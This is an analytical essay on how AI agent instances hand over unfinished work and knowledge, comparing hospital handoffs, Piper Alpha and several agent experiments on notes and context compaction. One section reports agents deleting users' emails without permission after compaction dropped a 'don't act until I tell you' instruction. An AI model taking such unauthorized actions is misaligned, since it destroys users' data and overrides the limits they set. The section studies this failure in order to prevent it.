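In the port campaign, the objectors' lawyers send long document requests just before the deadlines on days 21, 40 and 59. Instance 60 writes in its note, "They always send a request at the last minute. Keep two days free." On day 70, the campaign starts publishing its technical documents in advance to make such requests pointless. No request comes before the next deadline, on day 78, but on day 77 the lawyers submit a new expert report on noise. Instance 77 has kept two days free to gather documents but has no acoustics consultant available to answer the report.

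The note was accurate when instance 60 wrote it. But it gave no sign of how many requests lay behind the word "always", when they came, or what might bring them to an end. A more useful page about the lawyers would have looked like this on day 60:

| Part of the model | Belief | Evidence | Recheck or drop it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | They send document requests just before deadlines | Letters on days 19, 38 and 57 | A deadline passes without one, or the campaign changes how it releases documents |
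| Aim | They want delay more than a different design | They refused offers to move the quay on days 33 and 52 | They propose a design change themselves |
| Limit | They cannot afford technical experts | A junior lawyer signed every technical letter up to day 57 | An expert's name appears, or the objectors raise money |
| Likely reply | They treat a concession as weakness | They asked for more after the offer on night work on day 45 | They answer a concession with one of their own; until then, treat it as a guess from one case |

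Each date records when the event happened, so it stays the same however often later instances copy the page. Because the page lists the evidence, an instance that doubts a belief can find the letters in the record and correct the note. The last column includes the campaign's own actions because they are among the most likely reasons for an opponent to change. On day 70, that column would have prompted an instance to reconsider the habit before the lawyers had done anything different.

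How quickly to drop a belief is a matter of judgement. One deadline without a request might only mean that somebody was on holiday. Waiting for three contrary cases is reasonable when an agent faces dozens of similar tasks, but at the pace of these deadlines it would keep the belief in use until day 116. It would be safer to mark the habit as doubtful after the first deadline without a request and prepare for both possibilities. The old entry should stay on file, because the lawyers may go back to late requests once the campaign stops expecting them.

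The noise report also contradicts the belief that the objectors can't afford experts. An instance that updated only the entry about document requests would miss this, and might plan for the next hearing as if the port's engineers would still face questions only from a junior lawyer.

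## Handing over unfinished work, among people and between AI agents

A good page about the lawyers would help instance 61 of the port campaign understand its opponent, but not decide what to do first that morning. An instance also inherits its predecessor's unfinished work, such as an offer awaiting a reply or a report missing a chapter. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a handoff between health professionals as a transfer of information and accountability. Successors then have to answer for problems they did not cause and may not know about.

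How much gets lost depends partly on whether the predecessor is still around. In turnover, the predecessor is gone, as when the Chilean bank dismissed a loan officer, and the successor has only the files and whatever colleagues remember. In an overlap, the two work side by side and the successor can ask questions, as American units could during a relief in place. A hospital doctor going home at the end of a shift usually overlaps with the next one for a few minutes and may answer the phone later.

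### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed it and killed 167 people. Many of those involved died, so Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, had to piece together the likely sequence of events from survivors' accounts and documents. He reported in 1990.

Two pumps sent condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, into the pipeline to shore. Earlier that day the crew had taken pump A out of service for an overhaul, and contractors had removed its safety valve for testing. The contractors could not refit the valve before the shift changed at 6 p.m., so they left a metal plate over the opening. Occidental's system used a separate written permit for each job, so one permit covered the overhaul, which nobody had started, and another covered the valve.

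At about a quarter to ten, pump B stopped and would not restart. The night crew knew about the overhaul of pump A and knew that nobody had begun to take the pump apart, so they started to bring it back into service. They did not know about the valve, which was on a different deck from the pump. Condensate leaked around the plate, which was not tight, and exploded at about ten.

Someone had written down the missing fact, but staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, not the control room, and nobody mentioned the valve when the shifts changed. The night crew's information about pump A was accurate but incomplete, which made matters worse because it gave them good reason to think the pump was safe to use. One sentence about the valve at the six o'clock shift change would probably have prevented the first explosion. The death toll also had other causes, including neighbouring platforms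 that continued to pump oil and gas towards the fire.

### Shift changes in hospitals

Few shift changes end in disaster, so it takes a great many of them to measure what a better handoff is worth. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine North American hospitals, before and after the hospitals adopted a programme called I-PASS. The name lists what the outgoing doctor has to cover for each patient, on paper and in conversation:

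- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list, meaning the jobs still to do
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might go wrong and what to do if it does
- **S**ynthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back

Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed the patient, fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm not caused by error hardly changed, so the improvement probably wasn't just due to the later patients being easier to treat. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, while medication errors stayed about the same. The handover conversations still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

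Starmer and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme. At three of the nine hospitals, handoffs improved but the error rate did not clearly fall. The programme also included workshops, role play, observation by senior doctors and a poster campaign, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the list. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that eight of nine features of the handoffs were still better 18 months later, but there was no significant difference in outcomes such as readmission. Readmissions have many causes besides a poor handoff, so a real benefit could be hard to detect.

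Trainee doctors also hand over their patients permanently when they change wards every few weeks. *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients* (Denson, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) examined 230,701 discharges from ten American veterans' hospitals. It looked separately at changes of interns, who are in their first year of training, and of more senior residents. When both changed, 4.0 per cent of patients died in hospital, compared with 2.1 per cent of other patients, according to I.M. Matters' *End-of-rotation handoffs associated with in-hospital mortality, study finds* (2016). When only the intern changed, the figures were 3.5 and 2.0 per cent.

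Most of that gap comes from which patients were counted, not from handoffs. The count included only patients who were still in hospital on the day the doctors changed, and people who stay longer tend to be more seriously ill. After adjusting for age, other illnesses, length of stay and other factors, Denson and colleagues found that the odds of death were 18 per cent higher when both doctors changed and 12 per cent higher when only the intern did. In a stricter comparison, between patients admitted in the two days before a changeover and patients admitted on the same days of the week two weeks later, the difference in deaths was no longer significant.

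The study therefore gives reason to suspect that rotations cause deaths, but doesn't establish it. Parks, in *With handoff risk quantified, 3 ways to improve care transitions*, quotes an editorial by the physician Vineet Arora, who considered poor exchange of information a plausible cause. Among other causes, Arora suggested that the new team may not feel that a patient it did not admit is really its own. Arora also saw a possible benefit in changing doctors, because newcomers take a "fresh look" at a patient whom further treatment may not help. Doctors at seven of the ten hospitals relied mainly on written notes for these handoffs, and I.M. Matters quotes the editorial's objection that notes give the reader no chance to ask questions. One of Arora's suggestions is to stagger the rotations so that someone on the team always knows the patient.

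### Departures, disuse and knowing whom to ask

Organisations forget things even when nobody leaves, because people lose skills they don't practise. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) separated this loss from the loss caused by staff leaving, using records of about 613,000 ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers sent whichever crew was near and free, so experienced paramedics could not pick the easy cases.

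Their model treats experience as a stock that fades:

e(t) = λe(t − 1) + φ(t)

Here e(t) is a paramedic's useful experience in a given quarter, φ(t) is the number of calls attended in the latest quarter, and λ is the share of older experience that is still useful. When a paramedic leaves, that person adds no new calls to the company's experience, and the old experience shrinks by a different factor, γ.

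David and Brachet estimated that, over a quarter, a company loses 23 per cent of the value of a paramedic's past experience through disuse, and a further 40 per cent of the original value if the paramedic leaves. After a year, it keeps about 35 per cent of the value if the paramedic stays and 2 per cent if not. They attribute about 62 per cent of all forgetting to turnover, assuming that a novice replaces the average paramedic. The practical effect is modest, since a paramedic with 50 per cent more experience saved only about 40 seconds per call.

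An AI instance with fixed weights does not lose skill between jobs, but every instance leaves at the end of its session, so the knowledge that carries over depends almost entirely on γ. A developer can raise γ with better notes and records, while an ambulance company can do little to retain a paramedic's feel for the roads once the paramedic has gone.

Departing colleagues also take their knowledge of what other people know. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory. Members of a group remember different things, and each has a rough idea of who remembers what. An officer who knows nothing about flood rules can handle a question about them if she knows which colleague to ask.

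Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote (1995) had groups of three people learn to assemble a radio. Groups that trained together later recalled more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately, largely because they knew who was good at which part. Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000) then gave separately trained people a written description of one another's skills, and those groups did about as well as the ones that had trained together. Text can therefore convey this kind of knowledge, at least in groups of three assembling a radio. The knowledge can also go out of date. Kyle Lewis and colleagues (2007) found that when one member of a group was replaced, the others tended to keep their old division of labour, which made the group perform worse.

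A successor instance needs to know that the acoustics firm's assistant has the original noise measurements, that the head of planning defers to the case officer on traffic, and that instance 31 spent a whole day on tidal surveys. A page listing such things can be short, because it only has to show where the knowledge is. The night crew on Piper Alpha could have read the permit for the valve if they had known there was a reason to go to the safety office. The successor has little need to know which of its predecessors was best at drafting, because they all had the same weights.

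### Handoff debt between coding agents

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured what happens when one AI agent takes over another's unfinished work. They use "handoff debt" to mean the extra effort a successor has to make because its predecessor's work is incomplete or hard to follow.

They began with 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software, each with tests that show whether a solution works. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, started on each task. The experimenters interrupted it after its first change to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 of the tasks got as far as that last stage, which made 181 interruption points in all. At each of them a successor received the original task and the code exactly as the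 predecessor had left it, along with one of the following:

- nothing else
- the full record of the predecessor's commands, edits and results
- free notes, a prose summary of that record
- structured notes, with fixed fields for the files changed, the latest test and its result, remaining doubts, what might need undoing and the next step

Qwen, Gemma and Devstral each served as the successor, for a total of 2,172 takeovers. In the table, an event is one action by the agent or one result returned to it.

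| Successor | Measure | Code only | Full record | Free notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen | Tasks solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Gemma | Tasks solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Devstral | Tasks solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

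Any account of the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20 to 59 per cent and the total text the successor had to process by 42 to 63 per cent. The full record made the opening prompt about nine times as long as the notes did, but it still reduced the total text because a successor that had read it explored much less afterwards.

The gains in solved tasks were smaller. The full record helped all three successors, but the notes made a statistically clear difference only for Devstral. At 61 of the 181 interruption points, the code already solved the task. Devstral broke these solutions 23 per cent of the time when given only the code, but less than 2 per cent of the time with free notes. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with free notes. On the 110 tasks that were simply unfinished, free notes raised its success rate only from 13.6 to 16.4 per cent.

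Successors given only the code struggled most when they took over just after the predecessor had reacted to a failed test. At that point Qwen needed a median of 122 events, compared with about 100 or fewer at the other interruption points, and Devstral needed 191. Before any test, the predecessor's knowledge of the problem is mostly a guess, and the guess is visible in the code. After a failed test, the predecessor learns how the guess was wrong and changes the code, which then no longer shows what it tried first or why that did not work. A successor cannot tell whether an odd line is a mistake or the fix for an earlier one, so it has to run the tests again and may well repeat the failed attempt.

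This explanation is convincing, but the tasks that reached a failed test were probably harder to begin with, just as the patients in the veterans' hospitals were sicker, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves. The full record was particularly valuable after a failed test, raising the share of tasks solved by 13 percentage points for Qwen and 19 for Devstral.

Negotiations also involve failed attempts that a successor needs to know about. Suppose that on day 84 of the port campaign, instance 84 offers the boatyard owner a new slipway in return for dropping his objection. The owner is furious, because the port promised his father a slipway thirty years ago and never built it. Instance 84 replaces the slipway with an annual payment in the draft agreement. If instance 85 sees only the draft, it finds a payment that costs more than a slipway, with no reason given, and might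 well reasonably suggest a slipway instead.

Missing this kind of information does relatively little harm in programming. A coding agent that does not know a test failed can run it again in a minute, but a second offer of the slipway to the boatyard owner would be taken as a real offer. The tasks were also short, at most four hours of a skilled person's time, and each involved a single handoff, while chains of many handoffs raise further problems. The main result seems solid for coding, because KC and Budathoki repeated the experiment with Gemma and Devstral as predecessors, and in every pairing the full record saved effort compared with the code alone.

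### Instructions that summaries drop

A note or summary usually describes the work, but some of what a successor needs to know isn't part of the work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent started deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced something similar in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added, "don't act until I tell you to." When the context reached 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to carry on.

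In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction not to. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so an agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context.

Wang and colleagues call such an instruction a side constraint. Removing it changes what the agent may do to reach its goal, but not the goal itself. They inserted constraints into long conversations and records of agents at work, then tested whether summaries kept them. On average, the summarising methods kept only 17 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest summariser tested, kept between 7 and 98 per cent depending on the material. The methods kept more of the constraints when the user repeated them, stressed their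 importance or gave them late in the conversation.

The average makes ordinary use look worse than it is, because the inserted constraints were often unrelated to the surrounding text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real coding sessions and found that 81 per cent of users' requirements survived into the next summary. Summaries dropped about 6 per cent of requirements describing what to build, but 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone.

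Developers usually ask a summariser to preserve the goal, the current state and the next steps. Such a summary can easily omit a prohibition, because obeying one produces no events to report. The evening notes in the port campaign would have the same weakness. If the company's director tells instance 20 never to discuss land prices with the councillors, and the subject does not come up for a month, daily progress notes have no obvious place for the rule.

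Wang and colleagues prevented most of this loss by recording users' constraints separately from the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a list, which the system attaches to every summary. The list kept more than 90 per cent of the constraints, and agents that received it complied in 93 to 96 per cent of tests.

Summaries can also add the summariser's own inferences, and according to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), an agent reading a summary cannot tell these from records of what happened. In 29 of the 35 failed runs analysed there, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in the summary. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) uses only tasks that an agent had solved without compaction, and the success rate fell to 68.5 per cent with the best summariser. Some summaries treated an open question as closed, and others reopened a possibility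 that the agent had ruled out. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) adds that an agent has little reason to look for missing material unless it is told what the summary left out.

### Checklists and questions

A standard list of headings seems to help doctors, yet structured notes did no better overall than free-form ones for coding agents. The two comparisons had different baselines. None of the hospitals had a standard handoff before I-PASS, so some outgoing doctors were leaving out essentials. In *Handoff Debt*, a model wrote the free-form notes from the predecessor's log, and they covered the investigation, edits, tests, remaining doubts and next steps, which is much of what the structured notes contained. The closest equivalent to the hospital result is the large difference between giving the next agent some note and giving it none.

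Fixed fields also help only when there is something to put in them. All three successors solved more tasks with structured notes than with free ones when the handoff came just after a test result, but fewer when it came after a first edit, with no result to report. In one case the structured note left it unclear whether the predecessor's changes had passed their tests, and the successor failed a task that it solved with the free note. The separate list of constraints helps for a different reason, which is that it preserves information a summariser working on its own often drops. For a campaign, it would make sense to let the predecessor write freely about the day but require a few headings for what the day's events will not bring to mind, such as standing prohibitions and failed attempts.

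The coding experiment had no equivalent of the last step in I-PASS, in which the receiver repeats the main points back. The successors had instructions to treat the notes as evidence and to check important claims against the code. They could not ask their predecessors questions, as a doctor can by phoning a colleague who has gone home, because an AI instance no longer exists once its session ends.

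However, if the developer has kept the full record, it can load that record into a new copy of the same model. The successor can then question this copy without filling its own context window with the old material. In some ways this is better than telephoning a human predecessor, because the copy will have forgotten nothing, even six months later. It works only if the developer still offers the same model and has kept more of the session than a compaction summary. If the record leaves out the model's reasoning, the copy may invent a plausible reason for something the original agent did.

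The successor would also have to realise that there was something to ask. Instance 85 would not ask about the slipway, because a slipway looks like a good idea. A read-back would catch this, and it is possible because two instances can run at the same time. Instance 84 could start its successor an hour before finishing, give it the note and ask what it intends to do about the boatyard. If the successor answered "offer a slipway", instance 84 could explain about the owner's father and add the story to the note. None of the experiments described here tried this. Instance 84 would have to begin while it still had room in its context window for the conversation.

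## Rules that take several instances to work out

A read-back can recover only what the predecessor knows. Questioning instance 59 of the port campaign would not have revealed why the planning office answered the campaign's letters so quickly, because no instance had connected the quick replies with the enclosed maps. The evidence was spread over weeks of letters, and each instance handled only one day's letters.

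This kind of loss is hard to measure in real work. When a successor makes a mistake, usually nobody can tell whether its predecessor failed to understand something or understood it but left it out of the note. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by building artificial worlds with known rules, which made it possible to check every note against the truth.

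### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

Each world is a small text game. The player reads a screen, replies with one to five short actions and sees what changes. A row of five marks shows the player's progress, and the score for one game, or "life", is the highest mark reached. A life ends when the player reaches the fifth mark, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops the game. The player is not told the goal in advance.

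One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the required dial settings by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the player has made one further move beforehand. If three moves pass without a correct completion, the life ends. None of these rules are on the screen, so a new player has to work out which actions make lamps change and lives end.

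Liu gave the objects invented names so that models could not rely on anything in their training data. Each world has sixteen layouts, and consecutive lives always use different ones. A sequence of moves that wins in one layout wins in another at most 5 per cent of the time, so a player has to pass on a rule rather than a list of winning moves to help its successor.

Every world comes with a list of five to eight facts about its rules and a "designer's note" that states them all in at most 300 characters, or about fifty words. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of lives with the designer's note and in 0.6 per cent without it, so even a weak model can act on rules stated this briefly. Such notes were still hard to write, and several that contained every rule failed this test until Liu reworded them.

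### Eight players with one life each

The main comparison is between a single agent that plays eight lives in one conversation, keeping everything it has seen, and a chain of eight agents that play one life each. Each agent in the chain receives only a note of up to 300 characters from its predecessor, except the first, which has none. Both the single agent and the chain meet the same layouts in the same order. Liu averaged the scores over the last four lives, when there had been time to learn.

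All six models did worse in the chain. The "share lost" in the table is the loss as a percentage of the single agent's gain over a player that starts with no information. The last column shows when the single agent was doing as well as the eighth member of the chain.

| Model | Chain | Single agent | Loss | Share lost | Equivalent life of the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.12 | 4.57 | 0.44 | 19% | 4.0 |
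| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.77 | 4.41 | 0.64 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.40 | 3.07 | 0.67 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.94 | 2.52 | 0.59 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.87 | 2.13 | 0.26 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.79 | 2.22 | 0.43 | 39% | 3.0 |

For four of the models, a chain of agents learned about as much in eight lives as a single agent did in four. The chains were still improving up to the last life.

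A model lost more marks in worlds that it needed longer to work out. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in the 13 worlds that the single agent solved within two lives. It lost 0.62 marks in the 20 worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or went unsolved. When one life is enough to understand a world, the note only needs to contain the answer.

The weaker models lost most in other worlds, which were easy for the two strongest. In the worlds that were hardest for the weaker models, even the single agent learned little, so there was little to lose. Liu concludes that a stronger model moves the loss to harder worlds, the ones it has only just become able to learn, rather than removing it. If that is right, the problem will persist in long campaigns as long as people keep giving better models harder campaigns.

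### Where the loss comes from

An ordinary handoff changes three things at once: a new agent takes over, it receives only a short text about the past, and the agent that wrote that text had itself seen only an earlier short text and one life. Liu ran two more kinds of chain to separate these effects. The table shows scores for GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| Letter | Liu's name | What the player starts each life with | What the writer of the note can read | Score |
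|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life | 1.65 |
| C | Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| F | Record relay | The record of every earlier life | (nobody writes a note) | 4.29 |
| M | Memory | Everything, because the same agent continues | (nobody writes a note) | 4.24 |

R is the ordinary chain and M the single agent, so the whole loss is M − R. It splits into three parts:

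M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the cost of changing the agent, since in both cases the player has the full history. F − C is the cost of squeezing that history into 300 characters once. C − R is the cost of doing so repeatedly, with each note based on the one before. For GPT-6.1 Sol the figures are

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Writing notes from notes therefore accounts for 70 per cent of the loss, and a single compression accounts for nearly all the rest. Changing the agent caused no measurable loss, although the uncertainty is about half a mark either way. With GPT-6 Astra, fresh agents that read the record did slightly better than the original agent.

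This supports the expectation that a successor with the same context knows as much as its predecessor. It held even though Liu's records contained only the screens and actions, not the players' reasoning. The reasoning might matter more in a negotiation, because the letters alone may not show why one side made an offer.

Writing each note from the full record recovered 82 per cent of the loss in GPT-6 Astra's ten worst worlds, but only 40 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model. A model that has trouble finding the rule in evidence from eight lives gains less from having that evidence.

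The percentages for the ten worst worlds are probably somewhat too high. Liu picked those worlds because the measured loss was largest there, and some of the chains must have done badly partly by chance. New chains in the same worlds would tend to score better regardless of what their writers could read. The result for all 56 worlds does not have this problem, and there access to the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, which recovers 61 per cent of the loss.

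### Longer notes and better instructions

Liu also varied the note's length and the instructions to its writer. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's scores in the same ten worlds, with a dash where Liu reports no result.

| Instructions to the writer | 300 characters | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a note for the next player | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Revise the note you received | 1.98 | – | – | – |
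| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 1.57 | 1.95 | – | – |
| Say what you verified and record what you could not explain | – | – | 3.49 | – |
| Write a note for the next player, after reading the full record | 3.47 | – | 3.47 | – |

None of the special instructions helped nearly as much as access to the record, and two seem to have made things slightly worse. The list of confirmed, excluded and open questions can include only the possibilities its writer has thought of, and in these worlds the right answer was often not among them.

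More space helped, up to a point. With 1,500 characters, an ordinary chain recovered 84 per cent of the loss, more than the 300-character notes written from the full record did. Liu attributes this to longer notes having room for observations as well as conclusions, such as that a certain lamp was blinking just before a life ended. A later player can interpret an observation that the writer could not.

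Agents at work usually write notes far longer than 300 characters, so they would lose less than 2.59 marks on tasks this small. But a day in a campaign also produces far more material than a short game. A busy day in the port campaign can fill half a million tokens, and a 5,000-word note would be about 1.4 per cent of that, so the writer would again have to leave out nearly all the raw observations.

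### Why missing facts stay missing

Liu had a separate model read each note and answer a multiple-choice question about every fact in the world, with "the note does not say" as one of the options. The share of facts that GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated correctly rose from 30 per cent after the first life to 50 per cent by the fifth, and then stayed there. If one note had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89 per cent of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 per cent of the time.

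Those two rates are almost enough to predict where the notes level off. Liu does not make the following calculation. It uses a formula from Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, who applied it to a chain of learners choosing between two languages. Here each fact is either right in the note or not. If p is the share of facts that one note has right, the share in the next note is

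p′ = 0.89p + 0.14(1 − p)

The share stops changing when the facts lost at each handoff (0.11p) equal the facts gained (0.14(1 − p)), which happens at

p = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 0.56

So the notes should settle at 56 per cent of the facts, near the 50 per cent that Liu observed. Each handoff leaves three quarters of the remaining gap to that level, because 1 − 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.75. If the first note has 30 per cent of the facts, the fifth should have 48 per cent and the eighth 53 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's rates, 87 and 15 per cent, give a final level of 54 per cent, and its notes also reached 50 per cent.

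The match doesn't prove the model is right, because the model leaves a lot out. It treats a wrong fact like a missing one, which does little harm because wrong facts were rare. It also ignores the 300-character limit, which may force a writer to drop one fact to make room for another, and the chance that one rule helps a player find the next.

More seriously, it assumes that all facts are equally easy to find, so that every fact would eventually turn up in a long enough chain. Some facts are obvious in any life, but others may never appear in a note, and an average of about half can hide this difference. In one group of worlds, where players had to infer what an indicator meant from several settings, only 17 per cent of the facts in GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes were right.

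The calculation also assumes that each world's rules can be observed again in every life, so later players have a chance to rediscover what an earlier one lost. But many important events in a campaign happen only once. The director of the port company told instance 20 never to discuss land prices with the councillors, and later instances can't learn this by watching the councillors. For such a fact, the 14 per cent chance of rediscovery falls to zero, and with an 89 per cent chance of surviving each handoff, it has only a 44 per cent chance of surviving seven. A campaign should therefore copy one-off facts unchanged into a permanent file and let later instances work on the patterns that recur.

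### Chains of people playing video games

Liu modelled the experiment on an earlier one with human players, which had a more encouraging result. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues arranged 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game. Before each game they read a message from the previous player, and afterwards they edited it for the next player. Their pay depended partly on how well the next player did.

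The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about one and a half more on average. Messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with other people who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average individual, in roughly the same number of lives. They also report a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' results in each game. That correlation alone shows only that the same games were hard for both groups, so the evidence that chains did as well as individuals is the levels they reached.

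People may be better than language models at writing and using such messages, but the experiments also differed in ways that favoured the human chains. The players could write as much as they liked and had two lives in which to test an idea. Their successors played the same levels, so advice about a particular route was still useful. The games also resembled classic arcade games, in which people have a good idea of what keys, doors and monsters do. Tessler and colleagues suggest that editing an inherited message may have helped, since it keeps old knowledge in place by default. When Liu gave GPT-6.1 Sol the same instruction, its score rose only from 1.65 to 1.98, so editing is unlikely to explain much of the difference. People can play Liu's worlds, but nobody has yet reported how a human chain does in them.

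Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a program that learns the same video games. It keeps 20 candidate sets of rules and judges each by how well it predicts what has happened in the game and how likely someone who believed those rules would be to write the advice the program received. A language model estimates that likelihood. The program plans its moves with the best candidate and bases its advice to others on that candidate alone.

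In chains of ten copies with two lives each, performance improved over the generations in eight of the ten games. In the other two, the first copy had already mastered the game. Colas and colleagues compared each chain with its own first generation, not with a single player given twenty lives, so the experiment does not show whether a chain loses anything.

Advice can hold a chain back. In the game Plaque Attack, a player can either destroy the attackers or win back the bases they have damaged. A message usually described only one strategy, which sometimes steered later players away from the other and made them do worse than earlier ones. Wrong advice had a similar effect outside the chains. A person and a copy of the program received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous, and both avoided the blocks for their first three lives. Other players touched them about five times in that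 period and could see that they were harmless.

Chains can also improve something that nobody in them understands. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, had people take turns adjusting a wheel to make it roll faster. They tested participants' understanding by asking which of two wheels would be faster. The wheels got faster over the generations, but participants did not get better at explaining or predicting their speed. When people also passed on their theories about the wheel, progress was no faster. The theories were mostly too simple, and they narrowed what successors tried.

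This qualifies Liu's title. An agent that has not worked out a rule cannot write it down, but it can hand over a product that happens to follow the rule, and a successor can copy that product. In the port campaign, the map survived this way until instance 60 dropped it.

### Drifting towards what the model already expects

When a fact drops out of a chain of notes, the next instance usually fills the gap with whatever seems likely. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, gives a precise version of this. Griffiths and Kalish studied learners who follow Bayes' rule:

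p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a rule of grammar, and d is the data a learner receives. The prior, p(h), is the probability the learner gives h before seeing any data, and p(h | d) is the probability after seeing d. Each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to p(h | d) and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that as a chain of learners grows, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. This happens because the influence of the original data weakens at every step, while every learner brings the same prior.

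Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used this result in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* to find out what GPT-4 expected about various quantities. In one test, they told it a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again about a man of that age, continuing the chain for 12 rounds. In most of the tests, chains started from several very different values but settled within about a dozen rounds on answers that reflected GPT-4's expectations. In a similar coin test, GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads, and its estimate set the chance of heads for the next ten flips. Most of these chains ended with a coin that nearly always landed on the same side.

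The mathematical result requires learners to choose among hypotheses at random, in proportion to their probability. If they always choose the likeliest one, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between them. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) draws this distinction between models that sample their answers and models that decide in a fixed way. The theory also assumes that learners see only their predecessor's output, which is the more important condition for a campaign.

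Instances of the same model have almost exactly the same prior expectations, so none of them is placed to stop a note from drifting toward what they all expect. Suppose instance 12 of the port campaign learns that the planning office uses "minor amendment" more narrowly than the national guidance does, and writes a sentence about it. Every later instance has read the national guidance in training. If one of them shortens the sentence to "minor amendments don't need a hearing", its successors will naturally read "minor amendments" in the national sense, and the local rule will be lost without any instance making an obvious mistake.

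Unlike the learners in the theory, these instances also get evidence from the planning office, which will sooner or later reject an amendment they thought was minor. Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, studied chains in which every learner also receives some evidence from the world. They found that knowledge builds up if each learner tells the next how plausible it finds each possible hypothesis, but not if it passes on only examples of what it did. A complete statement of these plausibilities is mathematically equivalent to passing on all the evidence so far.

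Most real notes fall between a few examples and a complete set of probabilities. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) tested such a case with chains of 10 to 30 people. Each person had to sort eight blocks into two kinds. They saw a slightly unreliable machine test some of the blocks, and they were given the previous person's sorting of all eight, but not how sure that person was. Accuracy improved over the first few people and then mostly levelled off, with errors remaining in the harder versions. Liu's notes also improved until the fifth life, then levelled off at half the facts.

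One remedy is to store degrees of belief. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe an agent that tries to use an online service, gets no answer several times and records that the service has failed. It then avoids the service and never finds out that the fault was temporary. Their system keeps several explanations side by side, each with its own probability. When new evidence of strength Δ supports an explanation with probability p, the probability becomes

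1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

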